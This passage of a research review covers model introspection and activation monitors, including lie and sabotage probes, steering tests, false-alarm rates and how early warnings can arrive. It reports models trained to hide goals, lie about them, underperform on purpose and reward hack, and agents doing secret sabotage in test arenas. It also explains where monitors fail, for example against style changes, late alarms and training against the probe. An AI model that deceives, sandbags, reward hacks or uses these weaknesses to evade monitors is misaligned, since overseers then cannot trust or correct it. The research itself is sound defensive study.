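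Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that a change to the input also changes the activations. A model could therefore detect a real change in its states but be wrong about the cause, much as a person may feel her heart racing and not know whether fear or coffee caused it. Consistent with this, Qwen did about as well when they told it, falsely, that they had retrained its weights as when they told it the truth.

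### Comparison with an outside observer

Siyuan Song and colleagues require a language model's report to be more accurate than an outside observer's guess, as Nisbett and Wilson did for people's reports. By their definition, which Lindsey quotes, a process is introspective only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computing or less.

In the work on removed injections and in the list task, the text before the answer is the same with and without an injection. An observer who sees only that text could do no better than chance, so a model that does better must be using information the observer doesn't have.

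Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered layers, attention heads and features in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions. He then asked the models whether anything had changed, and included sham trials in which nothing had. For comparison, he included an observer that saw only the visible output. The models' answers scored 0.5007, almost exactly the 0.5 expected by chance, so there was little accuracy to compare with the observer's. In Qwen2.5-7B the yes-or-no answer never varied, but the model gave lower confidence ratings after a real change, and these ratings scored 0.647.

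Ferrara also trained a simple classifier to read the activations directly. It separated real changes from shams with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. When it read activations closer to the output, it made no errors on new trials. The activations therefore contained information that was missing from the answers. These models were no better at reporting their own states than an observer who can read activations.

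Ferrara's results do not contradict the positive ones, because his interventions were more varied and had not been selected for being easy to report. The mechanistic study was limited to concepts that its models could locate, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no effect until they changed the prompt. Together, the experiments suggest that small models have the ability, but that it is narrow and often does not show in their answers.

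### Training models to report injections

If information about a planted state is available, training should be able to connect it to the report. Macar and colleagues describe work by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Demitri Africa, who trained models to report injections. For concepts absent from training, the best results were 95.5% for detecting the injection and 71.2% for naming the concept, with no false alarms. A model that Ferrara trained correctly identified all 100 real changes and all 100 shams in a test with new directions.

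Macar and colleagues needed to add only a single fixed vector to one layer of Gemma. They trained it on 400 concepts, and it raised detection of 100 others by about 75 percentage points, again without false alarms. The vector also helped when they injected the concept at a layer above it. They take this as a sign that the vector mostly amplifies an ability Gemma already has, and makes the model more willing to report what it detects.

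These results are encouraging for anyone who wants an honest account from a model, but training can also make a report less informative about the untrained model. A trained model may succeed because it has learned a new skill for one kind of disturbance, as Tang and colleagues' models seem to have done. Rivera and Africa's training also made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Which states a model can put into words

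Some concepts are much easier for a model to report than others. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* suggests that this depends more on how strongly the gate heads respond to an injection than on how large a disturbance it causes. For concepts that the models located well, the main change in the input to the gate heads was 8% to 22% larger than for concepts they located badly, but the heads responded to that change 20% to 80% more strongly because it was better aligned with what they detect. So a strong state may go unreported if no part of the model detects it well. The researchers did not change the alignment directly, so the evidence is only correlational.

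The mechanistic study cites *Verbalizable representions form a global workspace in language models*, published by Wes Gurnee and colleagues in July 2026, as characterizing which representations a model can put into words. A model's denial that it is in a particular state is some evidence that the state is absent only if the model can normally put states of that kind into words.

### States that arise naturally

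It is unclear how far these results apply to states that a model forms by itself in ordinary use. The evidence carriers and gates seem to respond to activity that does not fit the context. Injected concepts are out of place by design, but most natural states fit the context. When a model reads a bread recipe, for example, its representation of bread fits, so the gates should not respond. If a model gradually formed a plan to cheat on a task, each step might follow from the one before, and a detector of unusual activity could miss the plan.

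The experiment with the substituted word comes closest to a natural case. Without any injection, the models could usually tell that a word was not their own, and the injections suggest that they did so partly by using their earlier activations. Nobody had trained this useful ability for the experiment, but it only requires comparing a word with what the model was about to write, which is much simpler than describing a motive or a plan.

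Pearson-Vogel and colleagues made a first attempt to test whether a model can report a state closer to a motive. They used a version of Qwen that had become broadly misaligned, behaving badly in many situations, after training on a narrow set of examples. This version processed the opening of the conversation, and the original model then answered the question about its earlier states, so the stored activations came from a misaligned model's own processing rather than from an added vector. The probability of "yes" rose by only 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 11.9 points for unrelated questions with no clear answer. The researchers do not count this as detection. They describe the test as exploratory, and the original model may have had trouble using another model's activations, so the result leaves open whether a model could report such a state if the state had formed in its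 own processing.

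## What an activation monitor's reading is evidence of

In Ferrara's experiments, a simple classifier that read a model's activations found changes that the model's own answers missed. An activation monitor uses the same approach to look for lying, sabotage or other behaviour that worries developers. The activations cause the monitor's reading, but they may not cause the behaviour.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

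The simplest monitor is a linear probe. To build one that detects lies, researchers run a model on thousands of transcripts, some with a lie and some without, and record an activation h from each. The probe's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, plus a constant b:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

It then converts this score into a probability that the transcript contains a lie:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

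A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives about 88%. The researchers label each transcript y = 1 if it contains a lie and y = 0 if it doesn't. A program then adjusts the weights to make the average of this penalty as small as possible:

penalty = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

During training, if a transcript contains a lie, the probe's loss is 0.13 when it assigns a probability of 88% to a lie and 2.1 when it assigns 12%. Training the probe does not change the model. The researchers then test the probe on new transcripts, preferably of a different kind, because it may have learned a quirk of the training set.

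The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest transcript. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. To use the probe as an alarm, developers must also choose a threshold. A lower threshold catches more lies but raises more false alarms.

The weights show which numbers help the prediction, not which numbers change when the model lies. Suppose the first number in an activation is a signal of lying plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise. It therefore gives a large negative weight to a number that has nothing to do with lying. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives a general formula for the weights of one standard probe:

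w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and Σ describes how the components of the activations vary together within each class. The weights w and the difference Δμ can point in quite different directions, which matters when researchers try to use a probe to change a model's behaviour.

### Three explanations of a correct warning

Suppose an agent paying its user's bills sends $5,000 to a stranger, and a probe gives a high score just before the transfer. The activation that the probe read may have caused the transfer. For example, it might represent a plan to divert the money, which later layers used to produce the transfer.

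The activation and the act may instead have a common cause. If the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) included an instruction to divert the money, that instruction might produce both the activation and the transfer by separate paths, as the hidden coin does in machine B. The probe would still be useful as long as the same instruction kept producing both.

The probe may instead be detecting a feature of the text, such as the word "secretly", that happened to accompany theft in the training data. It would then also flag an agent that was summarizing a novel about fraud, and it would miss one that stole without using the word.

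### Steering and removal

Researchers can test whether an activation drives an act by changing it. They choose a direction d, which is a list of numbers scaled to length 1. They can steer the model by adding a multiple of d to the activation, as in concept injection, or they can remove d from it:

new h = h − (h · d)d

The dot product h · d measures how much of the direction d the activation h already contains. If the act becomes more common when researchers add d and rarer when they remove it, the activation probably helps cause the act. If the reading and the act merely share a common cause, or the reading merely reflects a feature of the text, adding or removing d should not change how often the act occurs.

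Steering a model strongly enough in any direction can disrupt it, so the test needs a comparison. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes experiments much like those of Cox and colleagues, in which a probe predicted a model's answer before its written reasoning began. Steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than steering at right angles to it, for every model and set of questions in the main experiment. But steering at right angles also had some effect, and in a reasoning model, steering in either direction didn't flip many answers.

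Many patterns that a probe can read fail this test. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model that never answered truthfully when it dealt with a rival. A probe recovered the truth from the model's activations perfectly, but small pushes along the probe's direction had no consistent effect on its answers. Because the model gave no truthful answers without the pushes, the experiment could only have detected an increase in them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports seven ways of choosing a direction that might make a model answer correctly more often, including one that used the probe's own weights. None worked consistently on new questions, though the tests were small.

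*Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that such patterns may be epiphenomenal, present in the activations but with no effect on the output. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) mentions a case in tool-using agents where a probe had an AUROC of 0.99 but the model still failed to act on what the probe could read.

If steering with a probe fails, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because the probe's weights may point in the wrong direction. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes probes restricted to directions that have a strong effect on the model. Their median accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes, but steering with them worked substantially better. The ordinary probes had evidently used some directions that predict a concept but have little effect on the model. *On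 Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) similarly warns that a probe that predicts whether a model's reasoning will end in a correct answer may not give the best direction for steering that reasoning.

Successful steering can also mislead. *Decodable but Not Corrected* points out that several features may share a direction. Steering along that direction to change one feature then disturbs the others, so the model's behavior may change because of a feature the probe was not meant to detect.

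### Holding the instruction or the wording fixed

Researchers can test whether a probe's reading and the act have a common source by holding the suspected source constant and checking whether the reading still varies with the act. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that one type of probe detected whether a model was under instructions to deceive, but not whether it deceived successfully. The instructions are therefore a likely common source of the reading and the deception. Such a probe could still warn developers that someone has told a model to deceive, even when the model's output is correct.

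Researchers can test whether a monitor is responding to a feature of the text by putting that feature in innocent transcripts. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misaligned models needs stronger evidence, describes such a test of published deception probes. Models gave wrong answers as an open joke, spoke as a medieval peasant with a peasant's beliefs, or translated a deceptive line that someone else had written. The probes often flagged these transcripts as deceptive.

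More varied training data can make probes less sensitive to style. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, probes trained on neutral examples failed after trivial changes of style. When the training data included four other styles, the probes also worked on styles absent from that data.

### Original activations and activations from a rereading

A monitor might also succeed because the text of an exchange makes the model's behaviour predictable. In that case, it should do just as well with activations from the same model reading a transcript afterwards. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*

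In the main task, four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters were given a personal story from an online forum and asked whether its author was in the wrong. They answered with a single letter and wrote no reasoning. The prompt included a hint about what the user thought. The researchers kept only the cases in which a model gave the hinted answer, between about 8,600 and 10,100 for each model. The monitor had to classify whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers had also run each case without the hint, so they could check the monitor's classification.

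These monitors were more powerful than linear probes. Each was a small set of extra weights that switched on after the model had answered and could use all the stored activations from the exchange. As a check, the researchers added a random vector or its opposite to a model's activations, much as in concept injection, and the monitors learned to classify which had been added.

The researchers then trained and tested separate monitors on four versions of each exchange:

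- Original: the exact prompt and answer. The researchers rebuilt the activations by replaying the same tokens, which worked almost exactly as well as using the live ones.
- System-prompted: the same exchange, word for word, after a note saying that it was a replay of an earlier run.
- Serialized: the same words, but with the whole exchange inside a single user message.
- Paraphrased: the same story in different words, written by another language model.

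Every monitor had to predict what the model had done in the original run. The researchers also tested two simpler predictors, the model's confidence and a self-report. They measured confidence by how much more probable the model had found the hinted answer than the alternative. For the self-report, the model answered the monitor's question without any training. The table gives the AUROC of each.

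| Source of the prediction | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Confidence | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Self-report | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The original activations gave the best results for every model, but they beat the strongest of the three altered versions by only 0.004 to 0.014. For Gemma-4-12B, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

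In a second task, two of the models decided whether to accept a change to a computer program, and a planted note said that a human had already approved it. The original activations again beat the strongest altered version by about 0.01. Oldfield and colleagues conclude that a monitor can recover most of its performance without the original activations, but that having them gives a modest but consistent advantage. They do not claim to know where the advantage comes from.

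### What the size of the difference implies

The difference between original and reread activations means something different for each explanation of a monitor's success:

| Explanation | If the difference is small | If the difference is large |
|---|---|---|
| The activation drives the act | The same state forms again when the model rereads the text | The state depended on the original context |
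| Common source | The source is in the text, such as the hint | The source arose in the original run and rereading does not recreate it |
| Feature of the text | This is what one would expect | This explanation is unlikely, unless the altered version lacks the feature |

A small difference is therefore compatible with all three explanations. The lead over the serialized and system-prompted versions is some evidence that the monitors used more than the words of the exchange, which were the same. But the unusual format or the added note may have made those versions slightly harder to read.

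The paraphrase results are more informative. In 13% to 17% of test cases, rewording the story changed whether the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. All the predictors did worse on these cases, but the original activations often had a comparatively large lead. The confidence measure's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on these cases than on the others. So the monitors were probably detecting more than how close the decision had been.

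Oldfield and colleagues also trained monitors on runs without the hint to predict whether the model would have followed it. The original activations helped here too. Because the model had not seen the hint, these activations cannot have contained a record of following it, but they may have contained a leaning about the story that would affect how the model responded to a hint. Testing whether that leaning drives the answer would require changing the leaning, which Oldfield and colleagues leave to later work.

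### Probes for sabotage

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried to build probes that detect knowing falsehoods (statements the model believes to be false) in realistic agents. They trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood. To be sure of the labels, they used statements that contradict something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact. In most transcripts, a model answers a question, someone asks whether the answer was accurate, and the model says yes or no. A check by another language model suggested that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

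Other models wrote nearly all of these transcripts, so the model under study was usually reading a lie rather than telling one. A probe trained this way can detect the model's own lies, which fits Oldfield and colleagues' finding that most of the useful information is still present when a model rereads the text.

The researchers tested the probes in SHADE-Arena, where agents carry out ordinary office tasks. In half of the runs, the system prompt also gave the agent a secret side task, such as sending $5,000 to a particular account while repaying the user's friends for a holiday. After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer "No." and then "Yes.", and used the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers.

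The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor, a language model that reads what the agent wrote and did. In BashArena, a set of system-administration and programming tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

The gap was sometimes much larger at a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent steps. In SHADE-Arena, when the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe flagged 73% of the steps after the sabotage began, while Qwen reading its own transcript flagged 30%. But when the agent was Kimi K3, the text monitor GPT-6.1 Sol flagged slightly more of these steps (65.1%) than the best probe did (64.5%).

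The comparison also favours the probes in one respect. The text monitors were not shown the agent's reasoning or the system prompt containing the side task, but the system prompt had shaped the activations that the probes read. A probe might therefore have detected the secret instruction, a common cause of the activations and the sabotage. The scoring partly guards against this by counting steps before the sabotage as innocent even though the instruction was already present, so a probe that detected only the instruction would have raised many false alarms. But a probe could still detect that an action did not match the user's request without detecting anything that caused the action.

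### False alarms

A false-positive rate of 1% per step is high for an agent that takes many steps. Qwen3.5-397B averaged about 31 steps in the honest SHADE-Arena runs, so a 1% rate would give about one false alarm for every three runs. Sabotage is also likely to be much rarer in ordinary use than in the test. If one step in 1,000 were sabotage, and the probe caught 73% of sabotage and flagged 1% of other steps, only about 7% of its alarms would be real.

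Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. On BashArena, they had to ask a more specific question about a hidden side task to limit them. Many of the honest tasks there require actions that resemble sabotage, such as changing the firewall's list of permitted addresses.

### Lies that the text does not reveal

The strongest evidence that these probes detect more than features of the text comes from a model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained. When business customers ask about renting computer chips, the model recommends a fictional company called Bird Labs, but it denies having a goal of doing so. It behaves normally with customers on the free tier, so the denial is true when made to them and a lie when made to business customers. The two system prompts differ only in the line that names the customer's tier. At a threshold that flagged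 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of the denials to free customers.

In another comparison, two models denied having the same hidden goal in transcripts with the same structure, but only one was lying. The probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. Someone who read only the transcripts could not have done so. The probe must have used a difference inside the models, but this does not show that the difference caused the lie.

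The probes did worst on a model trained to answer maths questions wrongly in English but correctly in Spanish, and to deny underperforming. Their AUROC on its denials was only 0.63, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation also included an earlier maths question and the model's wrong answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without such an example, the model may not believe that it underperforms, and write that their probes can "only be as accurate as the model's own belief".

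A probe for knowing falsehoods should not respond to a model that is sincerely wrong about itself, but that limit may not explain this case. The test included only lies in which the model's hidden written reasoning had revealed the goal, which is a reason to think the model believed it had that goal. The earlier wrong answer also puts evidence against the denial into the text, and the probes had learned to detect contradictions of that kind.

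### A monitor compared with a self-report

A monitor's main advantage over a self-report is that it works even when the model refuses to answer or lies. The monitor also performed better in Oldfield and colleagues' results. The self-report and the monitor on the original activations used the same exchange and almost the same question, but the self-report's AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.80, while the monitor's was at least 0.96. On the task with the planted note, the self-reports were close to chance. Much of the information was in the activations, but the model needed training before its answers expressed it.

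Hollinsworth and colleagues found a much smaller gap between self-report and probe for hidden goals. They measured self-report by how likely the model was to admit the lie compared with denying it, rather than by its actual answer, so a hesitant denial counted as partial evidence. Across eight models with hidden goals, the median AUROC was 0.913 for this self-report and 0.908 for the probe. In the sabotage tests, the best probes did better than the self-report. The hesitation in a model's denial of a goal may therefore reveal nearly as much as a probe of its activations.

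An activation monitor does not need the model to report its internal state. This advantage may not last, because training a model against a monitor can break the correlation the monitor relies on.

A monitor also depends on labels that come from outside the model. In the sabotage tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 decided which steps served the side task, usually from the step alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, to settle 40 disputed steps from a representative sample of SHADE-Arena, using the full transcript and the agent's reasoning. Opus agreed with the original label on only 9, but they had chosen these steps because the judgments conflicted. They estimate that showing Haiku the agent's reasoning would leave about 97% of all the labels unchanged. Still, a monitor can learn only the distinctions in its labels. A self-report could in principle describe a state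 that nobody had thought to label, but there would be no labels to check it against.

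## Whether a monitor's warning arrives before the act

A monitor that flags a theft after the money has gone can help an investigator, but it can't stop the transfer. To work in real time, a monitor needs a positive lead time, meaning that its warning must come early enough for something to intervene before the act. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee this, because a probe can separate lies from honest statements perfectly and still warn too late. In the sabotage tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes scored each step after the agent had taken it, so they could catch continuing sabotage but not prevent the first step.

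### The delays between a state and an intervention

Several things have to happen in order. The state forms, and the monitor reads the activation. Most monitors then pool their readings over several tokens, for instance by averaging them. The pooled score crosses a threshold, which sets off the warning. Finally, something has to intervene, such as a program that cancels the act or a person who reviews it. Each delay before the warning shortens the lead time:

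lead time = time from state to act − delay in reading − delay in pooling and crossing the threshold

The intervention must take less than this.

Suppose an agent writes one token every 20 milliseconds (ms). A plan to divert money appears in its activations at token 360, and the tool call that sends the money goes out 35 tokens (700 ms) later, at token 395. A monitor that checks every token can warn almost immediately, which gives a program plenty of time to cancel the call. But a monitor that checks every 50 tokens finds nothing at token 350 and fires at token 400, 100 ms after the call has gone out.

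Even the faster monitor leaves too little time for a person to intervene. Developers can avoid this problem by holding each tool call until a check is complete, so that a slow check delays the call rather than letting a theft through. This works well for single acts such as payments, but less well for text that appears on a user's screen as the model writes it, because the user would have to wait for every passage.

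### The cost of a separate checking model

Many developers check prompts and replies with a guard model, a separate language model trained to recognize harmful content. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, compare the delay this causes with the delay from a probe. With guard models, the total time is

L(guard) = T(prompt filter) + T(model) + T(reply filter) + 2T(network).

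The times add up because the reply filter cannot start until the model has finished, and the user sees nothing until the filter has finished too. A probe runs alongside the model on the same machine, so the total time is that of the slower of the two:

L(probe) = max(T(model), T(probe)).

If the model takes 400 ms, each filter 100 ms and each network delay 20 ms, a user waits 640 ms with guard models and 400 ms with a probe. Khatri and colleagues' probe ran in under 1 ms, while the model typically took 50 to 500 ms to generate its output. They cite guard-model times of 4 to 1,430 ms per turn. In the example of the diverted money, a guard model that started at token 360 and took 200 ms would leave 500 ms to stop the call. One that took 1,430 ms would finish 730 ms too late, unless the system held the call.

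Two other results support the claim that probes add little delay. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found that copying out one layer's activations added no measurable time to a forward pass of about 26 ms, though this did not include running the probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

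Khatri and colleagues also say that probes can stop a harmful reply partway through, but they did not test this. Their probe read a single activation, at the last token of the prompt, so it could warn before the reply began but could not respond to anything that happened during it.

### False alarms over a long output

Frequent checks give a monitor more chances to be wrong. If each check of a harmless reply raises a false alarm with probability p, and the checks are independent, the share of harmless replies flagged after n checks is

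1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A monitor that checks every token, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 per check, flags about 9.5% of harmless 1,000-token replies. At the same rate per check, a monitor that checks every 50 tokens flags only 0.2%, but it misses the tool call. To flag only 1% while still checking every token, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 per token. Lowering the rate that far usually requires a higher threshold, which delays some warnings and prevents others.

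Neighbouring activations are similar, so the checks are not independent. Gao points out that without assuming independence, the share could be anywhere between p and np, or 0.01% to 10% in this example. Developers can avoid this uncertainty by choosing the threshold from whole replies instead of single tokens, but they still need enough harmless replies to choose it safely. By Gao's formula, they need at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, and about 6,000 for a limit of 0.05%.

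A carefully chosen threshold can also fail on new tasks. Gao tested probes on an agent that had just read a tool result containing planted malicious instructions. Thresholds meant to give at most 10% false alarms gave 18.7% with the main activation probe and 20% when Gao combined it with information from the text. Another probe had a high AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once in ten attempts. Gao had planned for 40 such cases.

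### How averaging trades false alarms against delay

Averaging prevents a single stray reading from setting off the alarm, but it delays the warning. Suppose harmless tokens score about 0, tokens with the dangerous state score 5, and the alarm sounds above 3. Without averaging, the alarm sounds at the first dangerous token, but one stray reading of 4 also sets it off. If the monitor averages the last 16 tokens, a lone stray reading would have to exceed 48 to set it off, but the average doesn't pass 3 until the tenth dangerous token. In the earlier example this is token 369, which leaves 520 ms instead of 700 ms.

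A moving average that gives more weight to recent tokens is a compromise:

new average = ½ × new reading + ½ × old average

The average passes 3 at the second dangerous token, and a single stray reading has to exceed 6 to set off the alarm. Cunningham and colleagues train their probe with 16-token averages but use a moving average when the model is running, because the monitor then has to store only one number.

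Averaging can delay a warning, but it can also make one arrive earlier. Because it reduces noise, developers can lower the threshold without causing more false alarms, and a weak but persistent signal may then cross it sooner.

Statisticians have studied this problem for decades in settings such as factory quality control, where the aim is to notice a fault quickly without stopping the line too often. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applies their results to hallucinations, statements that a model makes up. If false alarms are rare, the average delay must be at least about

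ln γ / D,

where γ is the average number of tokens between false alarms and D measures how strongly each token's data distinguish a hallucination from a faithful statement. Itkin estimates D at 3.5, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens the minimum is ln 100 / 3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens. Since the minimum grows with the logarithm of γ, making false alarms 100 times rarer only doubles it.

Real detectors were much slower. The best ones took 11 to 13 tokens to flag the hallucinations they caught, compared with 31 for a simple linear classifier. All of them missed more than two thirds of the hallucinations, and the delay rose to 56 to 66 tokens once Itkin took the misses into account. Most of the improvement over the linear classifier came from a better score for each token, and about a quarter came from accumulating evidence across tokens. Itkin's detectors used word probabilities and features of the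 text, so probes that read activations may be faster or slower. One false alarm per 100 tokens is already far too many for most uses.

### Long inputs to Gemini

Pooling becomes harder when the input is very long. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Some of their test inputs contained a harmful request among about 900,000 tokens of ordinary code. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs, because training one on long inputs cost 22 times as much.

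Averaging over the whole input hides a short attack. If 20 tokens in a million score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.0002. Taking the highest score avoids this, but then any of the million tokens can cause a false alarm. The results show both problems:

| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
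| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe, learned weights for all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a checking model | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Kramár and colleagues selected the probe that takes the highest 10-token average. Its weighted error, which counts a false alarm on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as a missed attack, nearly matches that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But the probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story, while Flash missed 21%.

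The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Flash, so only those have to wait for the second model. This combination had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error are wide.

Google has since deployed probes based on this work in public versions of Gemini. A probe on the input can warn before the model starts writing, but it cannot detect a plan that forms while the model is writing. Kramár and colleagues studied only inputs, not whether a probe could flag a response partway through.

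### Monitoring a reply as the model writes it

Anthropic's probe runs during the reply to stop people from tricking Claude into explaining how to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An earlier Anthropic system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate checking models, which added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In the newer system, a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a checking model. The final score combines the probe's score with the checking model's.

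Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment, meaning that it classified requests without acting on the results. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of requests. In about 1,700 hours of trying to defeat the system, testers found one serious weakness but no method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

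These results provide little information about lead time. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes on recorded attacks, they counted an attack as stopped if the monitor flagged it at any point in the reply. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. If the flag comes late in the reply, the user may already have read most of the instructions he wanted.

### Reward hacking during generation

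Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by filling an answer with keywords that a grader looks for. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tested whether a model's activations reveal reward hacking while the model is still writing. They trained versions of Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on data containing between 0% and 100% examples of reward hacking. They then trained classifiers to distinguish the activations of the 0% and 100% versions, and also tested them on the versions in between.

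The monitor gives every token a probability of reward hacking and flags the reply if the average is at least 50%. Wilhelm and colleagues compared its decisions with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacks caught, and is 1 for a perfect monitor. For model versions trained on at least some reward hacking, the score ranged from 0.87 to 0.91 for Falcon, 0.76 to 0.96 for Llama and 0.78 to 0.90 for Qwen.

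When the models reasoned before answering, the timing of the signal differed between them. In Llama it was strongest near the beginning of the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon it rose late when only 5% or 10% of the training data was reward hacking, and was spread more evenly when the percentage was higher. These patterns held for reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens. A monitor would therefore have less time to act with Qwen than with Llama.

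However, the F1 scores above come from answers without reasoning, where the monitor averages over the whole answer and so can classify it only once it is complete. If the model reasons first, the monitor averages over the reasoning and could warn before the final answer. Wilhelm and colleagues did not test a monitor that could warn earlier. Their classifiers had also learned to distinguish differently trained models, so a high score at the start may reflect how the model was trained rather than a decision to cheat on the task at hand.

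### Detecting a state and predicting one

An early warning can come from detecting a state or from predicting it. An observer who sees Anna's face redden can detect her anger before she says anything. Another observer, who knows her well, might see that she is still calm after a third interruption but predict that a fourth will make her angry. Both could warn her colleague before she speaks, but the second observer's warning that she will get angry will be wrong if nobody interrupts her again.

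How developers train a probe influences whether it detects a problem or warns of it in advance. Two conversations may begin identically before one turns harmful. Cunningham and colleagues designed their training so that the probe can rate the shared beginning as harmless, which suits detection. By contrast, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, trained probes to respond during the 256 tokens before a repetition loop, a failure in which a model keeps writing the same thing until it reaches its length limit.

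De Negri and colleagues set the probes' alarm threshold so that at most 5% of normal replies in a separate set raised an alarm. In Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop, or about 2.7 to 4.6 seconds at 20 ms per token. In Mistral-7B, it came after the loop had started. Some alarms will precede a loop by luck, so they compared the probes with alarms placed at random positions. The probes gave early warnings more often than the random alarms did.

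AUROC poorly predicted which probes gave early warnings. On Apertus, probes at every layer had an AUROC above 0.96, but the best layer's probe flagged seven times as many of the last 256 tokens before the loop as the worst layer's. A rule that can never give an early warning, because it flags only the last token of a reply that reaches the length limit, had a nearly perfect AUROC.

Warnings of an agent's misconduct have so far come much closer to the act. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) had one agent press another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as a password, that the second agent had been told to protect. A probe read the second agent's activations just before it wrote each message or tool call. In Qwen3-32B, the probe flagged 82% of the outputs that revealed the secret, at a threshold set to flag 5% of outputs in harmless conversations.

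This leaves time to block the output before the agent writes it. But the probe was only modestly accurate at predicting a leak in the current or next round, and weak at predicting whether the agent would ever give in. The agent may not decide until the last moment, or the probe may be unable to detect an earlier decision. A classifier that used only the words of the conversation did nearly as well (an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.98), so much of the warning may come from how the conversation was going. Raghav also found that stopping at any alarm would end most harmless conversations, because false alarms add up.

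A probe may also detect a dangerous situation without predicting what the agent will do in it. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) reports that monitors trained to distinguish attacked agents from unattacked ones responded to the attack, not to the agent's upcoming action. When the same kinds of monitor were trained on examples of agents that did or did not go along with an attack, they detected some signal of the action in advance. The paper also describes a probe by Fomin and colleagues that perfectly separated the constructed examples but did not fire in any of the 143 real contexts the researchers checked.

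Even a correctly detected disposition may not lead to an act soon. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, put models trained on reward hacking into a text game with added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader. They used the activations at each step to predict the agent's next action. For Qwen, the AUROC was 0.769 for explicit cheating but only 0.565 for bad actions in general. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next word and facts about the situation, such as the previous action, raised the AUROC for bad actions in general to 0.667 but did not improve it for explicit cheating. The version trained entirely on reward hacking had the highest average reading, but the one trained on a half-and-half mixture cheated much more.
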